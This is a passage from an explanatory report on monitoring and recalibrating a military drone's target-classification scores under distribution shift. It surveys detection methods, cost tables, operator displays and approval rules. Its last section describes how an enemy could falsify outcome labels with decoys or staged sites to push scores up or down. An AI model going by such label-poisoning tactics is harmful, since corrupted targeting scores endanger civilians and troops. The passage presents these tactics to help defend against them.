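Machine labels can shorten the wait a little, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. Those experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, though, so a unit that wanted 5% would have to wait longer.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use no field labels. They train a second model on reference data to predict where the fielded model makes large errors, then set a threshold so that at most a fifth of the cases it flags have small errors. In the field, they track the share of flagged cases. The guarantee against false warnings requires that flagged cases with small errors are no more common in the field than in the reference data, which nobody can check without labels.

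On artificial shifts in four datasets, this method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its warnings were false. On US census data from other states and later years, it detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its warnings were false. The method would not warn of perfect decoys, because they would not raise the share of flagged cases.

A safer use of unlabelled data is to decide when to check more calls. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, describes an income model trained for California that was wrong 17.1% of the time in that state. The inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 14.9% in Washington, DC and 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao's method therefore uses changes in the inputs to trigger extra checks, but requires labels to trigger an alarm.

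Cao proves that any rule that uses only past labels to decide when to check has a minimum worst-case delay. If a unit checks a share $b$ of calls in normal conditions, the delay is roughly the number of labels needed for an alarm plus $1/b$. For a drone unit that checks 1% of its calls and needs 96 labels for an alarm, the delay is roughly 96 + 100 = 196 calls, provided it checks every call once it becomes suspicious. If it kept checking 1%, an alarm would take about 9,600 calls.

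If the harmful change also alters the images, using them to trigger checks can remove the extra wait of 100 calls. But a harmless change, such as the first snow, can make the software request almost every label. Decoys may not trigger any checks, so Cao also proposes a hybrid that keeps some of the budget for checks based on past labels.

### Has the enemy changed, or has the camera failed?

An alarm based on labels shows that the model is making more mistakes, but the right response depends on why. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates a change in how common an outcome is from a change in how well the scores predict it. The method uses the same formula as Platt scaling,

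$$P(\text{armed}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z),$$

where $z$ is the logit of the displayed probability that a vehicle is armed. If the scores are calibrated, the level $\alpha$ is 0 and the slope $\beta$ is 1.

In the example of the tank-like vehicles, label shift lowers the level to −1.39 and leaves the slope at 1. Replacing half of the armed vehicles with decoys lowers the level to −1.57 and the slope to 0.62. The unit can therefore use labels to tell apart these two changes, which need different responses, if it checks "other" calls as well as "armed" ones. A slope below 1 does not prove that there are decoys, because other changes can lower it too.

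Xu tests the slope without estimating the level. Suppose the model gives one vehicle a 0.9 chance of being armed and another a 0.5 chance, and exactly one turns out to be armed. If the slope is 1, the chance that it is the higher-scored vehicle is 90%. If the slope is 0.5, the chance is 75%. The level makes no difference because it multiplies both vehicles' odds by the same amount.

The experiments used a model that predicted which US mortgage borrowers would repay early. In data from January 2016 to August 2025, the level alarm first went off in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The alarm for a slope below the permitted minimum never went off for either model. A lender following these alarms would have adjusted the level and kept the model. A more sensitive test for any change in the slope detected a fall in the frozen model in April 2018. Each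 month's data covered 20,000 loans, far more outcomes than a drone unit is likely to have.

The problem may also lie in the data. Leest and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments on music subscribers were described earlier, distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that records it. A population change may require recalibration or retraining, whereas a fault needs to be repaired. If engineers lower a drone's scores to account for a dirty lens, the scores will be too low once someone cleans the lens.

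Their method uses maintenance records, such as failed database joins and the age of stored data, to copy known faults into the labelled reference data, then reweights those data to resemble the current population. On 12 public datasets with simulated missing data, its estimate of the F1 score was off by 2.6 points on average, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting alone and 4.8 for assuming no change.

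The method can also estimate how much a repair would help. In one simulated week, many records were missing customer profiles, but fixing this would have helped little, while correcting a payment code would have helped more. In another week, the method missed a sharp fall in performance when the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled. The main experiments assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault. A drone unit could come closer to meeting that assumption by logging camera changes, software versions and sensor errors alongside each call.

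### Recalibrate, retrain or hand over?

In their loan experiment, Rahman and Tabassum also tested retraining, which they assumed costs five times as much as recalibration. The ranking score is the chance that the model ranks a borrower who defaults above one who repays. The variation is the sum of the average yearly changes in the ranking score and the ECE.

| Policy, 2010–2018 | Mean ECE | Ranking score | Variation | Cost |
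|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0.035 | 0.608 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.026 | 0.608 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.025 | 0.661 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Respond only to large changes | 0.032 | 0.641 | 0.029 | 12 |

Recalibration achieved almost all of the improvement in ECE at a fifth of the assumed cost. Retraining was worthwhile mainly because it ranked borrowers better. Rahman and Tabassum prefer the selective policy, which retrained once and recalibrated twice, because it had the lowest variation. But a version that recalibrated only once had a mean ECE of 0.026 instead of 0.032, so an engineer who cares most about calibration would choose that version. Rahman and Tabassum also picked the policy's thresholds using the same years they tested it on, and the uncertainty ranges for variation overlap.

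Lamaakal and colleagues add the option of handing cases to people. Their software uses a random sample of recent labels to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit is at most 20%, the software may carry on, recalibrate, adapt the model or request labels. Otherwise it hands cases to people and schedules a return to an earlier version or retraining. The assumed costs are 0.05 for a label, 0.2 for recalibration, 0.3 for a handover, 1.5 for restoring an earlier version and 12 for retraining.

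They tested this on tissue images from a series of hospitals, with labels arriving 50 steps late.

| Policy | Cost | Steps with error above 20% | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Hand over uncertain cases only | 9.8 | 14 | 160 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapt the model constantly | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Choose actions without the upper limit | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
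| Choose actions with the upper limit | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

Raising alarms without responding to them cost little but left the model unsafe for longest. The results for the full method are harder to interpret because its published formula needs many labels. Even if every checked answer is right, the formula needs about 180 labels to bring the upper limit down to 20%. If 10% are wrong, it needs about 880, which would cost 44 at the assumed price, more than the reported cost of the whole run. A drone unit using this formula would probably spend most of its time handing decisions to people.

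Neither study includes an opponent, and their costs exclude the consequences of a mistaken strike. The studies support a rough division of cases, which the table extends to responses that neither study tested.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the score alone | The images have changed, but random checks still match the score | A few checks can miss a moderate fall |
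| Recalibrate | The scores still rank vehicles well but are too high or too low | The new scores may soon be out of date |
| Retrain | The model confuses new vehicles with old ones | It needs many labels and a new round of tests |
| Show a range | Labels are few or selective | The range may be too wide to act on |
| Withdraw the score | Conditions differ from any that the unit has checked | Operators may treat the bare label as certain |
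| Hand the decision to people | The error rate may be above the permitted limit | People who watch the same video may make the same mistakes |

### What to tell an operator

A display looks the same whether it shows 0.90 after an alarm, when that score is no longer trusted, or because nobody has checked any calls. Operators could tell these cases apart if the screen also gave the source of the score. It might read, "0.90 in tests. In the field, 28 of 40 random checks were right, 3 to 17 May, clear weather only." The 95% range for those checks is about 55 to 82%, so an operator would know not to rely on the 0.90, even in clear weather.

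The absence of an alarm can mean very little when few calls have been checked. If three of the first ten calls are wrong, the gambler's total is only about 2, far below the threshold of 20, although the true error rate may be 30%. The screen should therefore distinguish "no alarm after 10 checks" from "no alarm after 300 checks".

Sometimes it is better to show no number. If the unit has checked only clear-weather calls and the drone is now flying in cloud, the 28 out of 40 is weak evidence about the current call. The same is true if a patrol has just captured a new kind of decoy. In either case, the display could show "armed, confidence unverified" and give the reason. A range is more useful if it leads to a clear decision. For example, if an operator may act only above 0.85, a range of 55 to 82% rules out acting on the score alone.

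There is little evidence on how people react to such changes. Rahman and Tabassum argue that abrupt changes in scores can disrupt decision rules based on the old ones, and that a lender may need new approval for its cut-offs, but they did not test this on people. In an experiment reported in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that an update that made an AI adviser more accurate could make the human and the AI perform worse together if the AI began making mistakes where people had learned to trust it. The experiment changed the adviser's answers, so it does not show how a drone operator would react if a familiar 0.90 became 0.70 or disappeared. A unit could test this in an exercise by changing the display for half of its crews and comparing the two groups' decisions.

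### Who may approve a new score?

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires fielded weapons that have been changed to go through further verification and testing, including software tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, in which software may identify targets or point them out to an operator. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. Neither document sets a limit on calibration error.

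Recalibration needs some form of approval even when the model itself stays the same, because new scores can change what operators do. If operators act only above 0.85, they will no longer act on a case whose score drops from 0.90 to 0.80. Engineers might still regard a new temperature as a minor adjustment, because temperature scaling leaves every "armed" and "other" label unchanged.

Speed is the main argument for automatic updates. If the drone makes ten calls a day and its scores are 20 points too high, then over a 30-day review it would make 60 more mistakes than the scores imply. The enemy might also change tactics again before the review ends.

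A score fitted to 40 recent checks has a standard error of about 7 points, so frequent updates would often move it by several points by chance alone. Engineers can also miss failures in automatic updates if they fit and check the scores with the same kind of wrong labels, as Hanada and Futami found. Someone who did not fit the new scores should therefore check them, using labels that were not used in the fitting.

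A compromise is to approve the updating procedure in advance. The approval could specify the recalibration method, the minimum number of random checks and the largest automatic change, perhaps 0.05. If recalibration required a larger change, the software would withdraw the score until a person had reviewed it. A cap without withdrawal would be dangerous, because at 0.05 a week a score that should fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take four weeks to get there. The unit should also keep the previous version to restore if an update proves wrong.

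### Can an enemy corrupt the updates?

An enemy who knows that the unit learns from outcomes can try to falsify them. Suppose the software's score is the average of the last 300 labels, of which 270 are "right". If the enemy replaces wrecked armed vehicles with civilian ones before anyone inspects the site, and 30 correct calls are recorded as wrong, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and operators may ignore real threats.

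The enemy could also keep a score too high. Suppose 30 of every 100 "armed" calls are decoys, and 20 of those decoys contain enough fuel to burn like loaded vehicles. If analysts count every such fire as proof of an armed vehicle, 90 of the 100 calls will look right, and both the recalibration software and the alarm will treat a score of 0.90 as correct.

False reports of outcomes can also set off an alarm. With the multipliers above, five false reports of mistakes in a row raise the gambler's total from 1 to 32, which passes a threshold of 20. Passing a threshold of 1,000 takes ten in a row. Ville's inequality limits only the alarms that occur by chance when the labels are correct.

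Random checks make this kind of manipulation harder. If the unit checks 5% of its calls and the enemy cannot predict which, the enemy would have to stage about 600 sites to produce 30 false outcomes. Engineers can also record the source of every label, limit how much any one source can move the score, and refit without a source that turns out to be unreliable. Labels from instrumented ranges and friendly vehicles are harder for the enemy to falsify. If the model still does well on those but badly in the field, the enemy may have changed its vehicles or falsified the reports, and someone has to inspect the sites to find out which.

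Automatically changing scores can be unsafe in either direction. Scores that are too high can lead to strikes on the wrong vehicles, and scores that are too low can leave troops exposed to enemy vehicles. Letting the software withdraw a score but requiring a person to restore it would guard against mistaken strikes, but an enemy able to fake ten outcomes in a row could then remove the score just before an attack.
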